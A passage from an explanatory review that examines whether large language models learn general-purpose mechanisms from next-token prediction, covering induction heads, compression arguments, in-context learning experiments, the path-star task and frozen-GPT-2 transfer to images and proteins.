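# Do large language models learn a general-purpose mechanism from next-word prediction?

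## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that came next. Although nothing in this procedure is specific to arithmetic, photographs or robots, the trained network can do some work that seems to have little to do with text. Since about 2021, several researchers have suggested that this is because the network may have acquired general machinery, useful for other tasks, while learning to predict language.

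Number patterns are the simplest case. In the line "5 3 0, 3 5; 7 6 1, 6 7; 4 8 5,", each example swaps the first two digits and drops the third, so the answer is "8 4". In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested language models on much harder puzzles of this type, with two-dimensional grids written as rows of digits. The best model solved 85 of 800, given only a few worked examples of each. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested a stranger case, images, in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web text, and left nearly all of its weights unchanged. They fed it small photographs cut into square patches and reported that it classified them about as well as a network trained on the photographs from the start.

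### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Text enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Multiply those probabilities together and the product is the probability of the whole text. Take the logarithm, average it over the tokens and change the sign, and the result is the loss, the quantity that training drives down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

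$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The loss depends on these probabilities and on nothing else. Two networks that reach the same probabilities by quite different internal routes get the same score, so a low loss does not reveal which kind of route training has found.

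Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward network"). Following *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream after layer $\ell$ is

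$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

After the last layer, the network rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and the information a layer writes there stays available to every later layer unless a component deletes it.

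The MLP layer processes each token position separately, so only attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, forms a weighted sum of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it copies from them. This matters for the hypothesis because a head might select a position by a matching rule and then copy whatever is there, whether a name, a digit or part of an image.

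Very small models show the difference between a narrow rule and a general one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One layer of attention heads, with no MLP layer, adds rules about triples of particular tokens, with a gap allowed in the middle. In models with two such layers, they found induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. An induction head is more general than the "Barack" rule because it can work on any sequence that repeats itself, not only in texts about one man.

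### Where the hypothesis comes from

An early and rather sweeping version of the claim came from robotics. Jang (2021), in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, argued that the structure of language is the structure of generalisation. He proposed to "bolt generalization" onto robots and other non-verbal systems by putting a language model between light trained layers. He also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who takes the opposing view that GPT-2 is "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas".

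Jang was mostly interested in what one could do with a language model, while Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) conjectured about what is inside one. Their paper, *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveys ways to give a capacity for abstraction to agents that learn by trial and reward. The last item on their list is GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They suggested that enough sequential data with the right statistics might lead a large transformer to "find a general-purpose pattern completion mechanism in its parameter space". They concluded, however, that none of the techniques they reviewed implements anything like a template with slots that any content can fill, and that what each technique learns stays partly tied to the domain it came from.

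By the end of that year the claim had become slightly more confident and narrower in scope. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) calls it plausible that a model could acquire "a pattern completion mechanism with a degree of generality". In Shanahan's example, a prompt of nonsense words follows "brink" and "brank" with "brunk", follows "spliffy" and "splaffy" with "spluffy", and ends with "crick" and "crack". The likely continuation is "cruck". Shanahan reasons that human writing is full of series in which every item follows the same pattern, so completing the pattern will often give the most likely next token even when the items themselves are new. He adds that completing a pattern does not guarantee valid logic.

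The boldest statement is a short post from August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Transformer language models are doing something more general* (Numendil, 2022), which is marked as speculative, starts from reports that transformers trained on language transfer surprisingly well to areas as remote as offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded behaviour. Numendil concludes that well-trained transformers, whatever their task, all have weights in the same fairly small region of the possible settings, and that most of a training run is spent reaching that region. Numendil also guesses that induction heads may be what links the peculiar statistics of language to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

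The post thus claims both that the weights lie in a favourable region, from which many tasks are quick to learn, and that they contain a computation those tasks reuse. The first claim could be true without the second. Unlike a favourable region, induction heads are a specific computation that researchers can look for.

### Three versions and a rival

Here, a general mechanism means a computation inside the network that stays the same across subjects and on which performance in unrelated tasks causally depends. The dependence must be causal because a component can be active during both chess and French grammar without contributing to either. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means removing or neutralising the component and seeing what the model can no longer do.

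In the single-mechanism version of the claim, one such computation is mainly responsible for performance across unrelated tasks. If it were disabled, the model should fail at the number puzzles, the photographs and the made-up verbs alike, but it might still recall isolated facts. This is the most literal reading of Shanahan and Mitchell's phrase.

The toolkit version allows several reusable computations, each used for many tasks, such as one for copying and another for counting. If this version is correct, removing a model's copying component should make it worse at every task that needs copying, whether the text is chess notation or French, but should not affect its counting.

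According to the starting-point version, pretrained weights only make later training easier and contain no computation that is reused unchanged. Pretraining should then help a model learn a new task quickly if its weights can be changed, but most of that advantage should disappear if they are kept fixed. This version cannot by itself explain the "cruck" example, because the model completes that pattern without further training.

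The alternative to all of these is that the network may hold only narrow rules, each tied to particular tokens or a particular subject, but so many of them that they cover enough text to look general. Performance should then decline as tasks become less like the training text, and break when someone replaces familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defends a related view, that language models are models of the corpus they learned from and that we can learn little about human capacities from them. He builds on work about "shortcut automata", shallow computations that reach the result of a step-by-step process without taking all the steps. A shortcut can still apply to many subjects, though, so someone could accept both Klein's account and the toolkit version.

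A network with billions of weights could also learn a mixture of a few general mechanisms and many special cases. The dispute would then be about how much each contributes to the model's predictions, which behaviour alone will not settle. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that some in-context learning (doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights) follows from the statistical structure of the training data, whatever the architecture, and that this also holds for sequences other than language. If so, a model that picks up a pattern from its prompt is doing what a good predictor of its training data should do, and we would still need to find out how it does this.

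### Three ways of repurposing a model

The easiest way to apply a trained model to a new task is to write a new prompt. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so if the model solves the task, it does so with computation that was already in the network when training ended. Success is direct evidence that the model reuses this computation, but it isn't evidence that the computation is general if the training text contained many similar tasks.

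To test a language model on input other than text, researchers can freeze the body of the network and train new input and output layers around it. Lu and colleagues did this, and also retrained the vectors that mark position and the scaling parameters inside each layer. For the photographs, this came to about 0.086 percent of GPT-2's weights. The new layers handle one token at a time, so only the attention heads, which were trained on text, can combine information from different image patches. This setup alone doesn't show how much of the result comes from the language training and how much from the transformer design. Separating the two requires a comparison with the same network frozen with random weights, which Lu and colleagues also ran.

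The third way is to continue training all the weights on the new task. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge that this often beats prompting on benchmarks. It is the least informative of the three for this question, because faster learning or a better score could come from reusing a learned mechanism, from a good starting point, or merely from weights whose magnitudes make training easier.

### What counts as unrelated to text

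Every version of the claim refers to unrelated tasks, but "unrelated" is hard to define. Pixels and protein sequences at least differ from text as input. Prompts are always made of tokens, though, and web text includes tables, program code, and chess games in notation, so a model that continues a column of figures may be doing something that appeared many thousands of times in its training data. A strict test could require that the training text contain neither the task nor any close relative of it, and that the usual meaning of the symbols not help. Nobody can fully check this against trillions of tokens, so in practice relatedness is a matter of degree. Even Shanahan's nonsense words are not entirely unrelated to the training text, since English has "sing, sang, sung" and "ring, rang, rung".

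Mirchandani and colleagues knew that some of their grid puzzles might be in the training data. As a partial remedy, they replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The best model's score fell from 85 to an average of 44 over five such alphabets. Memorised answers can hardly explain the 44. The drop is harder to interpret, because a random alphabet removes both the help of memorised puzzles and anything useful the model had learned about digits.

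Another remedy is to control the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, when there was no program code to learn from. They tested a series of such models on a standard set of Python problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models improved slowly with scale but stayed far behind models of the same design trained on web text. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small modifications of the examples. In the most striking one, the prompt included a function that encodes a rotation cipher, and the model produced the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this hints at an understanding of inverse functions, though it required changing only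 one character, and rotation ciphers are far older than 1931. Some ability did carry over to an unfamiliar notation, but the gap between these models and those trained on web text suggests that most of a modern model's programming skill comes from training on program code.

Such control is imperfect. Levine and colleagues' filter missed some later documents, so their models contained some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although their paper describes models of this kind as free of contamination by construction.

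### Why assistants are poor evidence

A base model is trained only on next-token prediction, but the assistants that most people use have had much more training. *Foundations of GenIR* (2025) lists the usual stages as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the answers that raters prefer more likely. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. When an assistant solves an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, the ability may come from any of these stages, or from a tool outside the network, such as a calculator or a search engine.

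Shanahan writes that a fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only slightly skewed. That may correctly describe what the model computes, but it doesn't help identify which stage of training produced a given skill. Later stages can introduce things that the original text never contained. For example, Levine and colleagues used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the answers of their model, talkie, during reinforcement learning, and a smaller version of talkie produced listicles after this training.

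The same uncertainty applies to the grid puzzles. The model that solved 85 was text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's InstructGPT series, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Google's PaLM, a base model, solved 42. Further training cannot be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-001, an earlier model in the InstructGPT series, solved only 11. But the models differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap it explains.

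Testing a claim about next-token prediction therefore requires base models, or controls that isolate the effect of pretraining. Base models trained on recent web text do not entirely avoid the problem, because assistants generated some of that text. The talkie release includes useful controls. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the download page for the models, lists the base model, a version with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and a second base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation but trained on web text instead of old books. Researchers can compare the two base models to study the effect of the text, or compare the first base model with its tuned version to see what the later training added.

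## Why training on next-word prediction could produce general machinery

The training loss does not directly reward general mechanisms. The usual argument that they form anyway starts from the link between prediction and data compression, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit a document in as few bits as possible. Both can compute the model's probabilities for the next token, so the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the whole document takes the sum of these amounts, to within about two bits. That sum is the training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm and the averaging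 over tokens, so any change to the weights that lowers the loss on a text also shortens its code.

If a model would normally give a rare surname a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss on that surname is about ten bits. When the surname has already occurred in the document, a copying mechanism might raise the probability to one half, which reduces the loss by about nine bits, to one. The mechanism works equally well for a character's name in a novel, a variable in a program or a part number in a repair manual. A stored fact, such as the name of Burkina Faso's capital, might reduce the loss by just as much, but only in texts that mention it. If a chance to copy came once in every 100 tokens and the need for the fact once in every ten million, then over a billion tokens copying would reduce the total loss by about 90 million bits, and the fact would reduce it by about 900.

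Copying can also make predictions worse, because the probability it adds to the repeated token has to come from all the others. If it halves their probabilities, the loss rises by about one bit whenever a different token comes next, so copying lowers the average loss only if it is right more than about one time in ten. A network therefore predicts better if it learns when to copy as well as how, and the cues for that may differ between novels and programs. Even in this simple example, the best predictor might combine a general operation with a lot of context-specific knowledge about when to apply it.

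A more serious gap in the argument is that ordinary training doesn't count the size of the weights. A receiver who didn't have the model would need the weights too, and counting them would favour a short general rule over a long table of special cases. When they aren't counted, a network with enough room can store both the rule and the table. This matters less if training passes through the data only once, because the receiver could then train an identical model in step with the sender, without being sent the weights. The sum of the losses over the run would be the length of a complete code. By that measure, a rule that works on new documents is worth more than a memorised passage, which helps only if the passage appears again.

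Experiments in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that brevity is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained transformers to memorise which points of a network diagram, or graph, were directly connected. A lookup table would have been enough, but the models arranged the vectors for the points to reflect how many steps apart two points were, even for pairs that never occurred together in training. This arrangement can take as much space to describe as the table, so brevity cannot explain why the models learned it instead. In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers trace the effect to a bias of gradient descent, but they leave its cause in transformers an open question.

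### What Solomonoff's predictor proves

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the compression idea to its limit in the 1960s. His ideal predictor considers every program that a universal computer $U$ could run. It gives a sequence $x$ the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs that reproduce the data so far dominate the prediction of what comes next.

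Suppose the data come from a source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The theorem limits how many extra bits $M$ needs, on average, compared with a coder who knew the source exactly. The limit is the length of the shortest program that describes the source, plus a constant, and it covers the entire sequence, however long. If the description takes 10,000 bits, $M$ uses roughly 10,000 extra bits at most, whether the sequence has a thousand tokens or a billion. Prediction alone is therefore enough, in principle, to pick up any computable regularity in the data, whether in grammar, arithmetic or a board game.

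A trained transformer differs greatly from $M$. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, whereas a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation per token, and gradient descent adjusts one set of weights instead of comparing all programs. Training may therefore never find a regularity that $M$ would find easily. The theorem also doesn't specify how a good predictor is organised inside. $M$ itself is a weighted sum over infinitely many separate programs. The weighting procedure could be called a general mechanism, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training on text to produce anything like it. The theorem applies to every kind of sequence, and researchers have used language models to compress images and audio, but how well a particular network does this has to be tested by experiment.

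### Data that favour reading the prompt over memorising

The copying example assumed that text repeats within a document. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied this property and several others to see when a network learns from its prompt and when it memorises. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, then a final image whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights. If the character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could instead copy the label from the earlier example. Both methods gave the right answer, so the model could learn either one during training.

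Chan and colleagues then tested in-context learning and recall separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned their labels at random in each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the examples in that sequence. To test recall, they used familiar characters with no example in the sequence.

Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon. In the bursty sequences of this experiment, the final character appeared three times among the eight examples. Models whose training data contained more of these sequences became better at in-context learning and worse at recall. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did giving each character several possible labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. In-context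 learning needed both burstiness and many rare classes. One would expect this from counting bits, because a stored label for a rare character is seldom useful, while reading labels from the sequence works for every character.

Large language models can do both, but in these experiments the two abilities traded off against each other. Chan and colleagues got them to coexist by making some characters far more common than others. They set the frequency of the character at rank $x$ in proportion to $1/x^{\alpha}$, which is called a Zipfian distribution. With $\alpha = 0$, every character was equally common and the models did well only at in-context learning. With $\alpha$ near 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the models also recalled the ten most common characters. They never memorised the rare ones. The researchers note that the best value of $\alpha$ may differ in other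 training set-ups.

Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance at in-context learning on these data. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* gives an argument that does not depend on the architecture, so this failure may not extend to all recurrent networks or all tasks. More troubling for the hypothesis, some of the transformers lost part of their in-context learning as training continued and came to rely on stored labels instead, so a general method can form early in training and later be partly replaced by memorization.

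### How training can build what the next token does not need

Many general mechanisms need preparatory steps that may not help predict the token immediately after them, so it is not obvious how training on next-token prediction could produce these steps. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) answer this question in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by splitting up the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight during training.

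They choose one layer and one position $i$ in the sequence and look at the vector in the residual stream there. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the gradient blocked from passing through the chosen vector. Then

$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

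Direct learning comes from the prediction made at the chosen position. Pre-caching comes from later predictions, since attention heads at later positions can use what the network computed earlier. Circuit sharing is everything that bypasses the chosen vector. It still affects that vector because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions also runs at the others. The formula is always true because the blocked terms cancel when the three parts are added. Only experiments can show how much each part contributes.

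Two small tasks show the difference. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens and then must produce the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it must produce the token that most often followed the letter A. This takes two steps, much like those of an induction head. The network must first mark the positions just after each A, then collect the tokens there. During the random part of the sequence, neither the running count nor the marks help predict the next token.

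Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers normally, with pre-caching blocked, with circuit sharing blocked, and with both blocked. To block circuit sharing, they used separate weights for the two halves of the sequence. They then tested how well a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal vectors, could recover the count or the marks during the random part. The probe did worst on the models with both blocked. Almost every model still solved Majority. On Conditioned Majority, the models without pre-caching reached only 76 percent accuracy, while the others reached 99 to 100 percent, because nothing in their training rewarded the first of the two steps. The researchers suspect that the normally trained models learned a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, whereas the models with separate weights showed clear signs of pre-caching.

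Their larger test used OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on move lists from Othello games. Earlier researchers had recovered the board state from the internal vectors of such networks, but later researchers found this internal board unreliable, especially when two different boards allowed the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues divided the occupied squares into those where flipping the piece would change the legal next moves and those where it would not. They then repeated the training run exactly and measured, batch by batch, how far each part of the gradient pushed the board representation towards its final form. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals, with positive numbers indicating a push towards the final form.

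| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the interval for direct learning includes zero, while the intervals for the other two parts lie above zero. This would explain why the network represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less well. The result comes from a single training run of a six-layer network, and the values for individual squares were noisy. It explains a representation that is useful throughout a game, which is still far from a computation that is useful across unrelated subjects.

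The results for language are similar. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, and blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, an increase of about 1.1 bits per token. Blocking it barely affected the parts of speech and grammatical relations they tested, since direct learning was enough for these. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracks a token's position in the story.

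Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training of a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, they used an approximation, removing one feature at a time and comparing the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Among 14,565 features, those related to program code, mathematics or text structure were more likely than others to lie at either extreme, affecting almost only the next token or mostly later ones. This fits the idea that formal text requires multi-step computation, although the method describes only the finished model, not how training produced it. The features with the most delayed effects were not the most useful for reading off tokens several places ahead. The researchers take this as evidence that such look-ahead arises mostly because nearby predictions need similar information, not because the model plans.

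### When training settles on the wrong mechanism

Next-token training can also reward a shortcut so well that the network never learns the computation the task requires. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The model receives a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a start point, written as a shuffled list of connections. It is also given the end point of one arm and has to write out the path from the start to that point. If the arms are 5-2-9-1 and 5-7-4-8 and the goal is 8, the answer is 5, 7, 4, 8. The only difficult step is choosing between 2 and 7, and working backwards from 8 makes that easy.

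During training, however, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it is predicting. Given the 7, it can predict the 4 by finding the connection that begins with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's movements. The cheat predicts every token except the one that chooses the arm, so only that token can teach the model to trace the whole path backwards. If each of $l$ steps could be any of $C$ candidate operations, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong, the search covers about $C^l$ combinations with no partial credit.

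The models fitted their training examples perfectly but could only guess on new graphs of exactly the same shape. GPT-2 Large, already trained on web text, scored 48.9 percent with two arms, 19.4 percent with five and 10.3 percent with ten. Mamba, which is not a transformer, did about the same. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path in reverse, GPT-2 Large scored above 99 percent, so the network could represent a solution. They also note that something like an induction head could carry out the cheat. This is a problem for a simple version of the compression argument, because here a reusable lookup operation stops the model from learning the right algorithm.

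It is unclear how far this problem extends beyond star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it might affect how models plot stories, but they did not test this, and they are unsure whether it affects ordinary text generation. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure in all 11 of his training runs at each graph size. When he kept the connections of each arm together and in order, and put the question before the graph, all the runs succeeded. In his later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training, made the original task learnable with otherwise standard next-token training, though success fell as the graphs grew. Frydenlund argues that the cheat matters less than whether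 the training examples let the model learn the backward search in pieces.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a more striking exception when they had a model memorise one very large star graph in its weights, trained it to write the paths to some of the end points, and tested it on the others. Next-token training, which fails when the graph is in the prompt, succeeded here as long as the model was trained on each connection in both directions. The arrangement of points by distance, described above, had turned a long chain of lookups into something closer to a single step.

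Other researchers have changed the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several future tokens beats next-token training on star graphs, number puzzles and logic problems across a range of model sizes. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five arms, and only a model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports near-perfect results on every graph shape tested, using a model that also predicts its own next internal state. These methods succeed where plain next-token training on the same task fails, so next-token training does not always produce a computation that would improve prediction.

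The loss also doesn't favour a single mechanism over several. It is a sum over tokens, so a copying component and a counting component can each lower it on different tokens. Merging them would lower it further only if the merged version predicted better or freed capacity that the network needed for something else. Training on text therefore encourages computations that help predict many documents, which fits the toolkit version of the claim at least as well as the single-mechanism version.

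## Language-trained weights reused on images, proteins and control tasks

If training on text rewards computations that help with many kinds of document, some of those computations might also help with data that isn't text. Researchers have tested this by applying language-trained weights to photographs, proteins, recordings of simulated robots or electricity readings.

### Frozen GPT-2 on seven tasks

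The best-known test is the frozen GPT-2 experiment by Lu and colleagues, which covered seven tasks. In bit memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of the five again with about half its bits hidden, and must restore the missing ones. In bit XOR, it must mark the positions at which two strings of five bits differ. In ListOps, it must evaluate nested expressions such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], whose value is 4. In MNIST, it must identify handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10, it must sort small photographs into ten classes. CIFAR-10 LRA is a harder version that presents each photograph in greyscale as a sequence of 1,024 single pixels. In the last task, the network is given a protein as a sequence of amino acids and must assign it to one of 1,195 folds, the shapes that proteins take.

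The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the first five rows, the body of the network is frozen and only the source of its weights differs. The last row is for transformers trained fully on the task itself, and some of its figures come from earlier papers.

| Weights in the body | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
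| Language (GPT-2) | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Images | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Random, scaled like GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| Random | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Full training on the task | 100 | 100 | 38 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 42 | 9 |

Frozen GPT-2 came close to full training on most tasks and beat it on the protein-fold task. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that its layers perform computation that does not depend on the type of data, which would favour the toolkit version or even the single-mechanism version. Their headline CIFAR-10 accuracy was 72.1 percent, slightly above full training, but it came from a 36-layer GPT-2. The 12-layer model in the table reached 68.2 percent. The fully trained network had only three layers because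 deeper ones were unstable to train.

Much of this success needs no language training. A frozen transformer with random weights solved bit XOR perfectly and scored only 6.5 points below the language-trained one on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 below it on ListOps. The transformer's design evidently matters, since a frozen random LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) scored only 34.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 on ListOps. Language weights shortened the training of the new layers on some tasks. The random transformer needed about forty times as many steps on bit XOR and three or four times as many on bit memory, ListOps and MNIST, but no more on CIFAR-10 or protein folds.

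Lu and colleagues also tested whether the advantage came only from the scale of GPT-2's weights. They drew new random weights with the same mean and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, which keeps the scale but removes everything else GPT-2 had learned. These weights were enough for a perfect score on bit memory and for most of the advantage on ListOps and MNIST. On those tasks the result fits a weak form of the starting-point version, since a better scale for the weights is not a computation. But on the photographs in CIFAR-10, accuracy with these weights fell to 56.5 percent, lower than with ordinary random weights, so the trained arrangement of the weights must have contributed something there.

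Image-trained weights did better than language-trained weights on both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect, but worst of all on protein folds. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins, like language, may be built from discrete units with a kind of grammar. If that is right, what transfers depends on the structure that two kinds of data share. This is easier to explain if the model learned several reusable computations rather than one.

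A ListOps experiment by Lu and colleagues also gives some evidence about what the trained attention heads contribute. Using only the first two layers and a random input layer, the pretrained network scored 36 percent and the random one 16 percent. With six layers, the scores were 38 and 35 percent. The trained heads seem to combine information from across the expression in fewer layers, but a deeper random network scores nearly as well. This modestly supports the toolkit version, although the scale of the weights could also explain part of the result.

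### The same experiment with tuned learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except protein folds. Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021). They ran each setting three times and chose the rate on separate validation data, which the original code did not have.

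They also found a fault in the ListOps data. The expressions are between 500 and 2,000 tokens long, but the code cut them off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, so no network could have solved the longer ones. The earlier ListOps scores, nearly all between 34 and 38 percent, are therefore a poor basis for comparing sets of weights. After they repaired the fault and tuned the rates, the accuracies in percent were as follows.

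| Body of the network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Language, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, then fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Language, then fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen language weights still did better than frozen random weights on all four tasks, but worse than full training, by eleven points or more on ListOps and CIFAR-10. The original learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where fully trained networks' accuracy collapses. On CIFAR-10 LRA, any lower rate would have put full training ahead of the frozen language weights. Lu and colleagues had reported that training all of GPT-2's layers on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy to 32.9 percent, but with a suitable learning rate it reached 77.7 percent.

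Tuning shrank the advantage of language weights over random ones on MNIST from 6.3 points to half a point, because the random network had been badly tuned, but increased it on CIFAR-10 LRA from 2.5 points to 10.5. Language weights closed part of the gap between a frozen random network and one trained fully from scratch: 10.5 of 17.8 points on CIFAR-10 LRA, 7.2 of 18.7 on ListOps and 4.5 of 16.0 on CIFAR-10. Some of what GPT-2 learned from text therefore works unchanged on other data, as the toolkit version predicts, but the frozen layers lack much of what these tasks require. Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the test with weights that match only GPT-2's statistics, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the scale of the weights.

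In their last row, where every weight could change, starting from language weights helped clearly on CIFAR-10 LRA, slightly on MNIST, and not at all on the other two tasks. The paper's text gives the gain on CIFAR-10 LRA as 4.8 percent, but the accuracies in its table, 67.8 and 62.0, differ by 5.8 points. On every task except ListOps, the fully trained network that began with language weights was also the quickest to reach the frozen network's accuracy. These results fit the idea that language weights are a favourable starting point, but they don't rule out reuse.

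Another way to look for reuse after full training is to test whether a network keeps its old abilities. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with a transformer trained on images, not language. After further training on each of four tasks, it measured how well the network's internal vectors still separated the classes of CIFAR-10. Training on other photographs, or on photographs projected onto a sphere, left the classes at least as distinct as before. Training on audio clips or on electrical signals from arm muscles made them harder to tell apart, and longer training made this worse. Ma and colleagues interpreted the damage as a sign that the network reused less of its earlier learning. This evidence is indirect, since a network might preserve its old features without using them for the new task. But it suggests that reuse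 depends on how similar the two kinds of data are, which would not be the case for a mechanism equally useful for everything.

### What an untrained transformer can already do

Frozen random networks did surprisingly well in both sets of experiments. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied such networks directly. They trained only the vectors that represent input tokens and positions, and the output layer, of two-layer transformers, leaving the attention heads and MLP layers at their random initial values.

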